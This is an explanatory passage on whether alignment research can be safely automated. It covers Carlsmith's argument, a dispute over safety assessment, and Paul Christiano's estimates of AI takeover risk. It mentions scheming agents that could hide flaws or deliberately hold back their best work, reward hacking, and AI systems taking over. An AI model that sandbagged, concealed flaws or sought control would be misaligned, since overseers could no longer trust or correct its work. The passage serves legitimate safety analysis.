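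People have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, and Carlsmith expects them to be able to evaluate experiments on AI models too. These are in some ways easier than experiments in biology, because researchers can inspect and change every part of a model and rerun the experiment within hours. People are much worse at agreeing about philosophy or the distant future, so conceptual research is the main worry.

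Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to get better at evaluating the rest. Agents could, for example, run thousands of tests of debate on questions with known answers, or plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. They could also study how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones.

Evaluators can also judge a piece of work partly by the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and the suspect doesn't seem clever enough to have invented it. Similarly, good evidence that an agent is honestly trying to help would make its research easier to trust, even where nobody can check all of it.

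Carlsmith wants agents that are as good as the best human alignment researchers and can work much faster, which would not require anyone to judge superhuman research. Companies have strong reasons to solve the evaluation problem anyway, since they want to automate other work that is hard to evaluate, from business strategy to medical research.

The studies from 2026 fit this picture fairly well for tasks with a measurable score to improve, where agents did very well. Ordinary science has been harder, at least for the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested, though the failure was mostly in doing the research rather than in judging it.

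Carlsmith disagrees most sharply with Bowkis and colleagues about the safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that the assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. For an agent at the level of the best human researchers, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much help. Bowkis and colleagues think this is where a well-meaning research programme could go wrong. Excellent experiments would not settle the matter, since all the experiments in the example of the ten papers were fine, but they would help if some of them tested the shared theory itself.

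Carlsmith concludes that there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure is also plausible. Most of the optimistic argument depends on the agents not scheming. If they are scheming, they could hide flaws or hold back their best work, and evaluation would have to meet a much higher standard. Even good agents would need time to do the research, which developers in a race might not give them.

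Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification and now heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks that time may be very short. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He described the risk of AI systems taking over within that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go ahead as fast as they can. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

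According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving, which would make automated alignment research the main plan rather than a way of speeding up human work. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because a company that fears theft will find it hard to slow down later.

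Even if each approach is more likely to fail than to work, the chance that at least one works can be above 50 percent. Suppose there are three approaches and each has a 40 percent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 78 percent. If they all depend on the same assumption and fail together, the chance stays at 40 percent. If one does work, developers still have to be able to tell which one.
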